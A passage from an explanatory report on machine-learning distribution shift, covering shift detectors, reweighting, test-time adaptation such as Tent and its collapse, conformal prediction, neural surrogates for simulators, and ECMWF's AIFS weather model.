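Similar failures appear in robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 control models on tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Some made the same grasping movement even when the target object was missing or the instruction had been replaced with meaningless text. Changing the scene, camera, robot or instruction wording before a task began lowered average success by 25 to 42 percentage points. The two models with the lowest success under normal conditions also did worst after the changes, but among the 12 models that succeeded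 more than 90% of the time under normal conditions, success after the changes ranged from 53% to 71%. FastWAM, the second best of all 17 under normal conditions, succeeded only 56% of the time after the changes.

There is much less evidence on the strongest commercial models. *OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.7% on familiar kinds of image to 74.9% and 58.9% on two shifted sets, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old. Companies also rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to know whether a test image is unfamiliar to a current model.

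## Can a deployed model detect a shift and correct itself without labels?

Software can often detect that a model's data have changed, but you can't tell from unlabelled data alone whether the model's answers are still right. Any correction without labels depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same. A simple calculation may be enough if that assumption holds, but otherwise the correction can make the model worse.

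### Comparing old and new data

A shift detector compares a batch of new inputs with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well. One general method is a permutation test, which measures the distance between the two batches, for example the difference between their averages. The test then pools the inputs, splits them at random many times, and measures the distance for each split. If the original distance is larger than nearly all the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

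Comparing the model's outputs is often easier than comparing its inputs, because an image has thousands of pixels while the output may be a single number. The screening model from the first section, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, flags 18% of people when one in ten is ill. In a group of 1,000, the standard deviation of that share is about 1.2 percentage points. If the model flags 34% of a group that size, the result is about 13 standard deviations above the expected share, and something has almost certainly changed.

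With a million people, the standard deviation is only 0.04 points, so a rise from 18% to 18.2% would also count as a clear shift. Such a test measures how sure we can be that the data have changed, and with enough data it will detect changes too small to matter.

### Harmless alarms and invisible failures

Large shifts can be harmless too. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets, with models that predict from tables. On one income dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised the alarm every time.

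The CALD detector is designed to react only to harmful shifts. It briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict the model's original answers on the new batch while still answering a set of labelled old examples correctly. If the new batch resembles the old data, these two goals conflict, and the loss on the old examples stays high. If the batch is different, the retrained model can meet both goals, so CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

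CALD detected at least 99% of cases on six of the seven datasets with harmful shifts when using the better of two underlying models. But on two of the seven datasets with harmless shifts, it raised false alarms at least 92% of the time with either model. Nguyen and colleagues also chose a learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted, which a real user wouldn't have. However, a fixed rate gave similar detection on average.

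They then created concept shift on ten datasets by changing the correct answers and leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, CALD did no better than it did with no shift, and on the tenth it reacted to a slight change in the inputs that the sampling had accidentally caused. When they changed only how common each answer was, accuracy barely moved, but CALD clearly detected the shift on seven of the ten datasets.

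A monitor can correctly detect a shift without identifying its cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same shift can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. They reproduce the observed change on older, labelled data and measure its effect on the model. In tests with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally gave better estimates of the model's performance and of how much a repair would help.

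### Why an accuracy estimate needs an assumption

The correct answers can change while the inputs stay the same, as in the earlier example of swapped cat and dog labels. If the classifier was 90% accurate before the swap, it is 10% accurate afterward. Any method that uses only the inputs and the classifier's outputs must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 40 points in one of them.

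Methods meant to estimate or monitor accuracy without labels assume that such cases don't occur. One common signal is disagreement between models trained on the same data, which tends to be greater on inputs where the models do badly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) relies on this signal and states that it works only under certain assumptions about the shift. Hazratian and Zia calculate a score from a network's features, but only to rank saved versions from one training run, not to predict the accuracy of any of them.

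A few true labels can correct an error estimate based on machine-made labels. Suppose a second model labels all the new cases, and the deployed model's error rate measured against those labels is 12%. On a small random sample with true labels, the deployed model's error rate is 10% by the second model's labels but 15% by the true ones. Adding the five-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 17% for all the cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines true and machine-made labels in a similar way to calculate a lower bound on the current error. The system raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance, and it limits the rate of false alarms under any kind of shift.

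### Reweighting old examples

Under covariate shift, old labelled examples are still valid, but some kinds are too common among them and others too rare. Importance weighting corrects the mix:

error on new data = average over old examples of w(x) × (error on x), where w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x)

Suppose 90% of the old pictures were taken during the day and 10% at night, while the new ones are split equally. Each daytime picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each night picture gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the model is wrong on 5% of daytime pictures and 30% of night pictures, its error is 7.5% on the old mix, and the weighted average gives an error of 17.5% on the new mix. Developers can use the same weights in the training loss so that errors on night pictures count more.

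Large weights make the estimate noisy, because a few examples then count for a lot. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 old pictures with these weights give an estimate about as precise as 360 unweighted ones would. The weights are also hard to estimate. A common method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If there are equally many of each, the classifier's odds that an input is new are an estimate of that input's weight, but small errors in a probability close to 1 become large errors in the odds.

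The method fails completely where the old data had no coverage. If 20% of the new pictures show snow and none of the old ones did, P_old(x) is zero for snow, so the weight is infinite and there is no old example to apply it to. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of the other pictures, which contributes 4 points to the overall error. The overall error could then be anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on how many snow pictures the model gets wrong, and reweighting the old pictures cannot narrow that range.

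### Estimating a new prevalence

Label shift allows a simpler correction, because the screening model's sensitivity and specificity are still 90%. With a true prevalence of π, the share of positive results is

0.90π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.80π

If 34% of results are now positive, the true prevalence is (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 30%. Of every 100 people, 27 are true positives and 7 are false positives, so a positive result is right 79% of the time, compared with 50% when the prevalence was 10%. With more than two possible answers, the same reasoning gives one equation per answer, and the program solves them together.

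The divisor, 0.80, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For a poor model with 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity, the divisor would be 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the share of positive results would become an error of ten points in the estimated prevalence.

The formula gives a wrong answer with no warning if the shift is of another kind. Suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but a new scanner has lowered the specificity to 80%. The model then flags 27% of people, and the formula gives a prevalence of 21% because it assumes that only the prevalence has changed. Sometimes, though, the answer is obviously impossible. If only 6% of results were positive, the formula would give a prevalence of −5%, so the sensitivity or specificity must have changed (unless the sample was very small).

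### Adjusting the network with Tent

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself, using only the unlabelled inputs that arrive in use. Unlike the language-model agents described earlier, the model gets no feedback on its answers. The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed for image classifiers. It lowers the entropy of the model's predictions,

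H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. For two answers, H is 0.69 at 50:50 and 0.33 at 90:10. Wang and colleagues had found that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right.

Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals in each channel of the network. For each batch of images, it does the following:

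1. In every normalisation layer, it replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ saved from training with those of the current batch. Each signal x becomes (x − μ)/σ.
2. It multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β, both learned in training, and the network makes its predictions.
3. It computes the gradient of the average entropy with respect to every γ and β and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers it.
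4. It applies the new values to the next batch.

The first step alone can undo much of a simple change. If fog makes every signal in a channel larger by the same amount, subtracting the new mean removes the difference. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's weights, which limits the damage that adaptation can do. Taking one gradient step per batch also requires little compute.

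On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for replacing only the means and standard deviations. In one pass, it also cut the error of a model trained on photographed house numbers from 18.2% to 10.0% on handwritten digits. For a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, which is a much harder shift, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

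### How Tent reinforces errors

Tent has no way to tell a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. For two answers, let z be the log-odds of the first answer and p its probability. A gradient step that lowers the entropy changes z by

(learning rate) × z × p(1 − p)

This has the same sign as z, so the step strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers.

Because all the images share the same scales and shifts, adaptation can also push every prediction toward the most common one. Suppose five of ten tissue images show tumours, but after a distribution shift the model calls eight of them "normal" and two "tumour", each with a probability of 70%. The log-odds of "normal" are then +0.85 for eight images and −0.85 for two. Suppose also that adaptation can change only a single number that is added to all ten scores. With a learning rate of 1, the eight "normal" predictions outweigh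 the two "tumour" predictions, and the first step adds 0.11 to every score. The next step is larger because the two "tumour" predictions are now weaker. By the seventh step, the model calls all ten images normal, and the entropy of its predictions is still falling.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues found this pattern in real networks (*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, 2026). The table shows how often models predicted one class before and after entropy minimisation. The tissue model came from a different hospital.

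| New data and predicted class | True share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from hospital 4, "normal" | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue from hospital 5, "normal" | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs in heavy fog, "geyser" | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation brought the predictions closer to the true class shares when the initial bias was mild, but made the model collapse to a single answer when the bias was strong. The model may have predicted geysers because fog looks like steam.

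Nielen and colleagues propose dividing each image's entropy by the number of classes times the share of images with the same predicted class as that image. In the ten-image example, each "normal" image gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 and each "tumour" image 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5. The two groups' effects on the shared shift then cancel, so it stays at zero. With one type of network, this method raised average accuracy on four medical datasets by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for Tent, and it prevented every collapse on the tissue images.

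The weighting suits data in which the classes are about equally common. When images arrived grouped by class, so one class dominated each batch, the default version scored 42.2% on ImageNet-C with another type of network, while plain Tent scored 53.0%. Updating the estimate of the class shares more slowly raised the weighted version's score to 56.2%.

### Resetting the model

A model can also collapse after adapting well for a long time. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gave way to another. With nearly all the published methods they tested, including some designed to prevent collapse, the model eventually became less accurate than the same model with no adaptation. Their own method, RDumb, adapts the model by a variant of entropy minimisation and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps.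 The table shows average accuracy over five tests, three of them made from these streams.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.5% |
| New means and standard deviations only | 28.9% |
| Tent | 9.2% |
| EATA, which skips uncertain or repetitive inputs and penalises changes to the weights | 35.5% |
| RDumb | 37.9% |

Resetting works because the model adapts faster than it decays. On a separate set of corruptions, the underlying method reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. A reset therefore removes all the accumulated errors, and the model recovers quickly from it. A penalty on weight changes, by contrast, also slows useful adaptation.

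RDumb's accuracy drops sharply just after each reset, according to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). Someone also has to choose the reset interval, and the best choice can vary a lot. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), an interval of 1,000 gave an average accuracy of only 7.7%, while 20,000 gave 35.9%. Resetting when the model seemed close to collapse gave 38.3%. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets in response to signs of drift, such as a change in the entropy of the predictions, and gained 2 to 3 percentage points over RDumb on streams of a million images.

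### What newer benchmarks found

Tent has also improved average accuracy in later testing, but most of the gain comes from its simplest step. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested it on small photographs with 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, and updating the means and standard deviations alone raised it by 12.2. Tent did worse than no adaptation in 6 of the 75 conditions, all mild changes on which the original model was already at least 90% accurate. On slightly brightened pictures, for example, Tent lowered accuracy by about one point.

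They saw no collapse over 256 batches. This doesn't contradict Press and colleagues, whose streams were more than 117,000 batches long. Even those streams used artificial corruptions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, notes that most tests include at most a few dozen shifts, whereas a system in long use could encounter hundreds or thousands.

Most benchmarks also pause the incoming data while the model adapts. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) adds time limits. If a camera keeps sending pictures and adaptation is so slow that the system skips half of them, the adapted model has to be twice as accurate on the rest to match the unadapted one. *Tempora* compares nine methods in 240 combinations of time limit and corruption. The method that was most often the best without time limits was not the best in 211 of them, and no other method was consistently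 the best.

Progress has also been slow for models that combine images and text. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods under equal conditions. On ten datasets of specialised categories, such as types of aircraft, one version of CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy without adaptation. An early method called TPT, which adjusts a numerical form of the caption's wording for each image, raised this to 57.8%, and the best newer method reached 59.4%. On SigLIP, a similar model, most of the methods tested on these datasets didn't beat the unadapted model. Gains in accuracy also often made the models less trustworthy, as judged by measures such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

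### Prediction sets that widen when errors rise

A system can also respond to a shift by giving less precise answers. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a temperature forecast, developers take 99 past cases that the model didn't train on and sort its errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 6 degrees, a forecast of 20 degrees becomes a range from 14 to 26.

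The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. If the model is poor, the ranges are wide but still valid.

A shift breaks the guarantee because the new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. If all errors double, a range of ±6 covers only the share of cases that ±3 used to cover, perhaps 60%. Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that importance weights on the old cases can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, but only if the weights are known or can be estimated very accurately.

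Their own method needs no assumption about the shift, but it does need the true answers, which must arrive after each prediction. Let α be the acceptable share of misses, here 0.1, and α_t the value the program uses at time t to choose the size of the set. A smaller α_t gives a larger set. After each true answer, the program updates it:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so the value stays level when there are nine hits for every miss. If α_t falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer. It can't miss, so α_t rises again. Above one, the set is empty and must miss.

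These limits keep α_t between −γ and 1 + γ, so hits and misses have to balance in the long run. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. With α₁ = 0.1, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. In a test on the volatility of 12 stocks, the actual results were much better than this worst case. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, while sets with a fixed α failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

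The rule guarantees only a long-run average. Misses can cluster just after a shift, when they may matter most, and coverage can be far below 90% for a small group of people if it is higher for everyone else. A larger γ speeds up the response but makes the size of the sets vary more. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the sets are useful, since a program that listed every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answers the other time would also reach 90%. The rule can't react until the true answers arrive, which took weeks for the outpatient diagnostic system described in the first section.

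## How does a learned model replace a simulator?

In science and engineering, the correct answers often come from a simulator, a program that uses the laws of physics to calculate how air will flow around a car or how a storm will move. Simulators can be very slow. A surrogate model, also called an emulator, learns from a simulator's past results to give approximate answers much faster.

Most simulators solve partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity such as pressure changes over time to how it varies in space. The program divides space into cells and time into steps, then updates every cell at every step. Halving the cell width in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. Many programs must then also halve the time step, because nothing may travel much more than one cell per step, so the work grows 16-fold. Simulations that follow the atoms in a material typically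 need about a million steps to cover one nanosecond.

In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) simulated the steady airflow around six car designs, using about 22 million cells for each. A simulation took an average of 1 hour 47 minutes on 256 processor cores. At that rate, comparing thousands of shapes would take months.

To build a surrogate, developers run the simulator at a sample of settings, such as different car shapes, and fit a model to the results. They then query the model instead of the simulator. The total cost is

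(training runs) × (cost of one run) + (cost of training) + (queries) × (cost of one prediction)

Suppose a simulation takes an hour, and developers run 1,000 simulations and spend 200 hours training a surrogate on the results. If its predictions take almost no time, the surrogate starts to save time after 1,200 queries. When all the training data has to come from new simulations, the break-even point is always higher than the number of simulations used for training, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*.

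### The Gaussian process emulator

A Gaussian process emulator gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. It starts from a prior, which is an assumed mean and variance for the output before any simulations. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how closely the outputs at two settings x and x′ should be related. With a prior mean of zero and noiseless simulator outputs y, the emulator's prediction and variance at a new setting x are

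mean = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each simulated setting, and the matrix K holds the kernel values between every pair of simulated settings.

If a single run at x = 0 gave the value 2, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two settings, then K is 1. The mean at x is therefore 2 exp(−x²/2), and the variance is 1 − exp(−x²).

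| Setting x | Prediction | Variance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | exactly 2 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 | −0.35 to 2.77 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 | −1.94 to 1.98 |

At x = 3, the run at 0 provides almost no information, so the prediction returns to the prior mean of 0 and the variance to the prior variance of 1. Users can see from the high variance that the prediction is little more than a guess. Developers can also use the variance to choose the next simulation, running it where the variance is highest.

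The warning is reliable only if the kernel suits the simulator. The variance formula doesn't contain y, so the variance at x = 1 would still be 0.63 if the run had given 200 instead of 2. If the true output changes much faster with x than the kernel assumes, the variance will be too small. Developers therefore usually adjust the kernel to fit the runs. Gaussian processes also become slow with many runs, because the standard way of inverting K takes about 1,000 times as much computation for ten times as many runs.

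### Neural surrogates

Neural networks can handle larger training sets and predict a whole field at once, such as the pressure at every point on a car. A neural operator learns to turn one field into another, for example the permeability of rock into the pressure of the water flowing through it. In the Fourier neural operator, the best-known type, each layer updates an internal field g. One version of the update is

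new g = g + σ[F⁻¹(R · F(g)) + local term]

Here F splits the field into waves of different lengths. R multiplies each of the longer waves by learned weights and drops the shorter ones, and F⁻¹ turns the result back into a field. The local term handles short-range detail, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function.

The learned weights in R apply to waves rather than grid points, so the same network can run on a finer grid, but it may not predict the finer detail correctly. In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, Duraisamy (2026) trained an ordinary network to reproduce a sum of four waves of equal height. The shortest wave took 158 times as many training steps to learn as the longest. A surrogate can therefore have a small average error and still get sharp fronts or thin layers of fluid wrong.

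Graph networks suit irregular grids. Each grid point holds a set of numbers, and at every layer a small network combines them with the numbers from neighbouring points, so information travels one link further with each layer.

For processes that unfold over time, developers usually train a network to predict the state a fixed interval ahead. In Huang and Stuart's test on a swirling two-dimensional fluid, the reference simulator took 1,000 small steps for each unit of time, and the network took one.

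### How errors grow in a rollout

A long forecast requires a rollout, in which the program feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. Suppose every step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error ε:

e_{t+1} = L·e_t + ε

Starting from no error, the total after n steps is nε if L = 1, and ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this gives:

| L | Error after 100 steps |
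|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 26 |

When L is above 1, making each step more accurate helps little. If L is 1.05 and the per-step error ε is cut to a tenth, the accumulated error reaches 26 at step 147 instead of step 100.

Training can lower L, but *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) explains that in a chaotic system L has a minimum set by the system itself, because even two nearly identical true states move apart. Duraisamy puts the doubling time of small errors in atmospheric models at two to three days. With a doubling time of 2.5 days, a model with six-hour steps has an L of about 1.07, and an initial error grows 16-fold over a ten-day forecast. A surrogate's errors can also grow faster than the system's own instability would cause. In Duraisamy's tests on a simpler chaotic equation, the growth rate was typically a few times higher.

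Part of the excess may come from distribution shift. In ordinary training, the network receives a true state as input, but during a rollout it receives its own slightly wrong predictions. *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) describes this as a shift between training and use. On-policy training of language models addresses a similar mismatch.

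### Training for long rollouts

The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the training inputs but keep the correct next state as the target, so that the network learns to correct small errors. Some graph networks were trained this way in 2020. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) combines noise with training on rollouts and a penalty for predictions that violate the physical equations of an oil reservoir.

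Random noise may not resemble the errors a model makes. Rollout training uses those errors by running the model for s steps and minimising the average error over the steps. Huang and Stuart compared s = 1, 2 and 3. Longer training rollouts took more computing and memory. They made predictions more accurate, but errors still accumulated.

The pushforward method reduces the memory needed. As *FluxNet* (2026) describes it, the model runs for P steps, and the loss is

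(error after the first step) + (error after step P)

The program treats the earlier predictions as fixed inputs, so it doesn't have to trace the gradient back through the whole rollout.

Another option is to train the network to match how the simulator's output responds to small changes in its inputs. In *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026), this substantially slowed the growth of rollout errors but didn't stop it. Fine-tuning on rollouts can also make single-step predictions less accurate, as *Small Models, Strong Priors* reports.

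Duraisamy recommends returning to the simulator at regular intervals, because the simulator restores the fine detail that the network loses. If the network runs nine steps for every simulator step, and each of its steps takes a thousandth of the time, the combination is 9.9 times as fast as the simulator alone. The simulator can't correct a large error in a storm's position, though, so new observations are needed for that.

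### Weather forecasting

Learned surrogates have had their greatest success in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, IFS. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025 with round-the-clock support. On 1 July, ECMWF added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2026) announced that the second generation of both AIFS versions went live on 12 May 2026.

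AIFS is a graph-based network that predicts six hours ahead, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. *MAUSAM* (2025) describes how ECMWF trained it on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2018, then fine-tuned it on more recent operational data. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with short forecasts from a physical model. AIFS therefore depends on a physical model for its training data, but it can forecast better than that model because observations have corrected the states it is trained to predict.

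In ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the learned model AIFS had errors 5–15% lower than the physical model IFS for most variables in the medium range (up to 15 days). Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports an improvement of about 10% for rain and snow, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also predicted the position of tropical cyclones substantially better, but tended to underestimate their strength. It has a coarser grid than IFS (31 km compared with 9 km), and ECMWF still calls the physical model indispensable for high-resolution forecasts.

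AIFS makes a ten-day forecast in minutes on GPUs and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025). But each forecast still starts from an analysis, ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, and producing that analysis requires IFS, so the savings apply only to the forecast step.

Models trained to minimise squared error also tend to blur their forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 100 km/h to one of two towns and calm to the other, and each town is equally likely to be hit. Predicting 50 km/h for both gives the lowest expected squared error, even though neither town will have 50 km/h winds. Making many forecasts shows the two possibilities separately. The newer single-forecast version of AIFS blurs less but has slightly worse error scores. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still consider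 it more useful.

Other developers are reducing their dependence on analyses. Google uses a learned model, WeatherNext 3, in Search, Gemini and Maps (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). It gives hourly forecasts, with surface conditions on a 0.1-degree grid (about 11 km at the equator). Models trained only on analyses inherit the analyses' biases, so WeatherNext 3 also learns from weather stations and satellite estimates of rainfall (*WeatherNext 3*). ECMWF is testing forecasts made directly from observations, without an analysis (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). It also has an experimental version of AIFS that forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

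### When the starting data changed

The May 2026 upgrade of IFS caused a distribution shift for AIFS because IFS now estimated the same weather differently, partly due to a new treatment of sea ice and the ocean. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the first version of AIFS made errors up to 20% larger in temperatures near the ground when tested with the new estimates.

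ECMWF had only five months of data from early versions of the new system. When Chantry and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these data alone, it either overfitted or failed to learn the new patterns, depending on the learning rate. Mixing the new data with older operational data worked better, as replay does in other kinds of continual learning.

The repair was incomplete in the Arctic, where errors in near-surface temperature were about 30% higher than those of the old AIFS with the old analysis, when each model was scored against its own analysis. The decline was smaller when the models were scored against real observations. Clare and colleagues think the model was trained on too few winter examples of the new sea-ice treatment, and expect more data to help.

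### Weak baselines

Claims that neural networks outperform simulators are often less reliable outside weather forecasting. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research on equations related to fluids. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

Some articles compared methods at different levels of accuracy. In a two-dimensional flow problem, a solver on a 64 × 64 grid does about a 64th of the work it does on a 256 × 256 grid, because it has a 16th of the cells and can take time steps four times as long. Researchers who time a rough surrogate against the finer simulation can credit the network with a speedup that the solver could have achieved on a coarser grid. Other articles compared the surrogate with a numerical method that was slow for the problem.

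McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven of them. The table shows four of the ten.

| Problem | Published speed of the learned method | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, learned corrections to a coarse solver | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
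| One-dimensional advection (transport by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 80% mentioned speed or computing requirements in the abstract. Only 8% did so among 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equations directly and which researchers know to be slower than standard solvers for this purpose. The review covers articles available by April 2023 and excludes weather and climate models, so its 79% figure doesn't apply to those models.

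### Later comparisons

Huang and Stuart's 2026 study compared methods at equal accuracy, as advised, but favoured the networks by leaving out the computation needed to train them. At low to moderate accuracy, the networks were faster in all three tests. For the swirling fluid, they were about ten times faster on both ordinary processors and GPUs. For water flowing through rock, the network was only slightly faster on an ordinary processor but about ten times faster on a GPU. In that test, it did more arithmetic than the solver but was faster because its operations suit modern chips.

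At high accuracy, the standard solvers outperformed the networks in all three tests. Increasing the training set for the rock problem from 1,000 to 8,000 examples reduced the network's error only from 0.92% to 0.49%. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data, according to Huang and Stuart's fitted curve, and larger networks brought little further improvement. A finer grid can keep reducing a standard solver's error.

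Huang, Wang and colleagues counted the computation used for training in their own test on flow through rock. With 1,000 training examples, a Fourier neural operator needed about 30,000 queries to break even on a 64 × 64 grid and about 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The finer grid made the network slower but barely more accurate, so a standard solver could still match its accuracy on a coarse grid. When they reexamined the main application in the original paper on Fourier neural operators, each prediction was 440 times faster than a simulation, but the whole job was only about 1.5 times faster.

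### Why weather suits learned models

Weather forecasting avoids several of these problems. ECMWF compares AIFS with its own physical model, a strong baseline, on both accuracy and speed. Decades of reanalysis data already existed, so developers didn't have to run new simulations. Forecasting centres also make forecasts every day, so they can spread the computation used in training over a very large number of queries.

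Duraisamy adds three physical reasons. ERA5 has a resolution of about 25 km, which smooths away the small-scale turbulence that networks learn badly. Common error scores depend mostly on getting large weather patterns right. And a ten-day forecast lasts only three to five error-doubling times, so small errors have limited time to grow.

A rotating detonation engine, in which a combustion wave circles a chamber, is a much harder case. Duraisamy estimates that its fastest chemical reactions make errors grow so quickly that a few milliseconds of operation spans 10,000–100,000 characteristic error-growth times. The data can't be smoothed either, because the small-scale chemistry drives the detonation. Success with ordinary weather is therefore weak evidence that surrogates can replace simulators of such systems, or that weather models will cope with record extremes and a changed climate.

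## When do learned simulators fail outside their training conditions?

Learned simulators fail most clearly when their training data contain nothing like the conditions they must simulate. A weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones could not forecast one, and several climate emulators wrongly predict that land will cool when the oceans warm. But failure is not inevitable, since the newest weather models forecast record heat better than a leading physical model does.

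A surrogate's predictions can be wrong because they differ from what its simulator would have calculated, or because the simulator itself is wrong. Training on more simulator runs can correct the first kind of error, but detecting the second requires real-world observations.

### A wrong simulator can fit the data

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, set out the standard way to combine a simulator with observations. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, writes their model as

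y = ρ m(x, θ) + d(x) + ε

where y is an observation, m(x, θ) is the simulator's output in conditions x with adjustable parameters θ, and ρ is a scaling factor. The discrepancy d(x) is the simulator's own error, and ε is measurement noise. Using a surrogate in place of m adds a further error, the difference between surrogate and simulator.

Calibration means choosing θ so that the simulator fits the observations. Suppose the true drag on a vehicle is its speed squared, but a simulator calculates it as θ times the speed. Engineers measure the drag only at speed 2, where it is 4. With θ = 2 (and ρ = 1), the simulator matches this measurement exactly. At speed 6 it gives 12, while the true drag is 36. A surrogate that reproduced the simulator perfectly would also give 12, so comparing the two would reveal no error.

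The discrepancy term doesn't solve this problem. Setting θ to 1 and the discrepancy to 2 fits the measurement just as well, so we can't tell from the data which split is right. According to *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017), the method can give unreasonable parameter values even though its predictions are more robust. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) describes later methods that choose parameters by minimizing the squared discrepancy. In the drag example, that rule would give θ = 2, and the simulator would still fail at speed 6.

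### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a weather model can extrapolate by removing strong storms from its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The team deleted every moment from the 1979–2015 ERA5 reanalysis at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data. They trained one version of the model, FourCastNet, on the remaining data and two more for comparison, one on all the data and the other on a set of the same reduced size that kept every strong storm.

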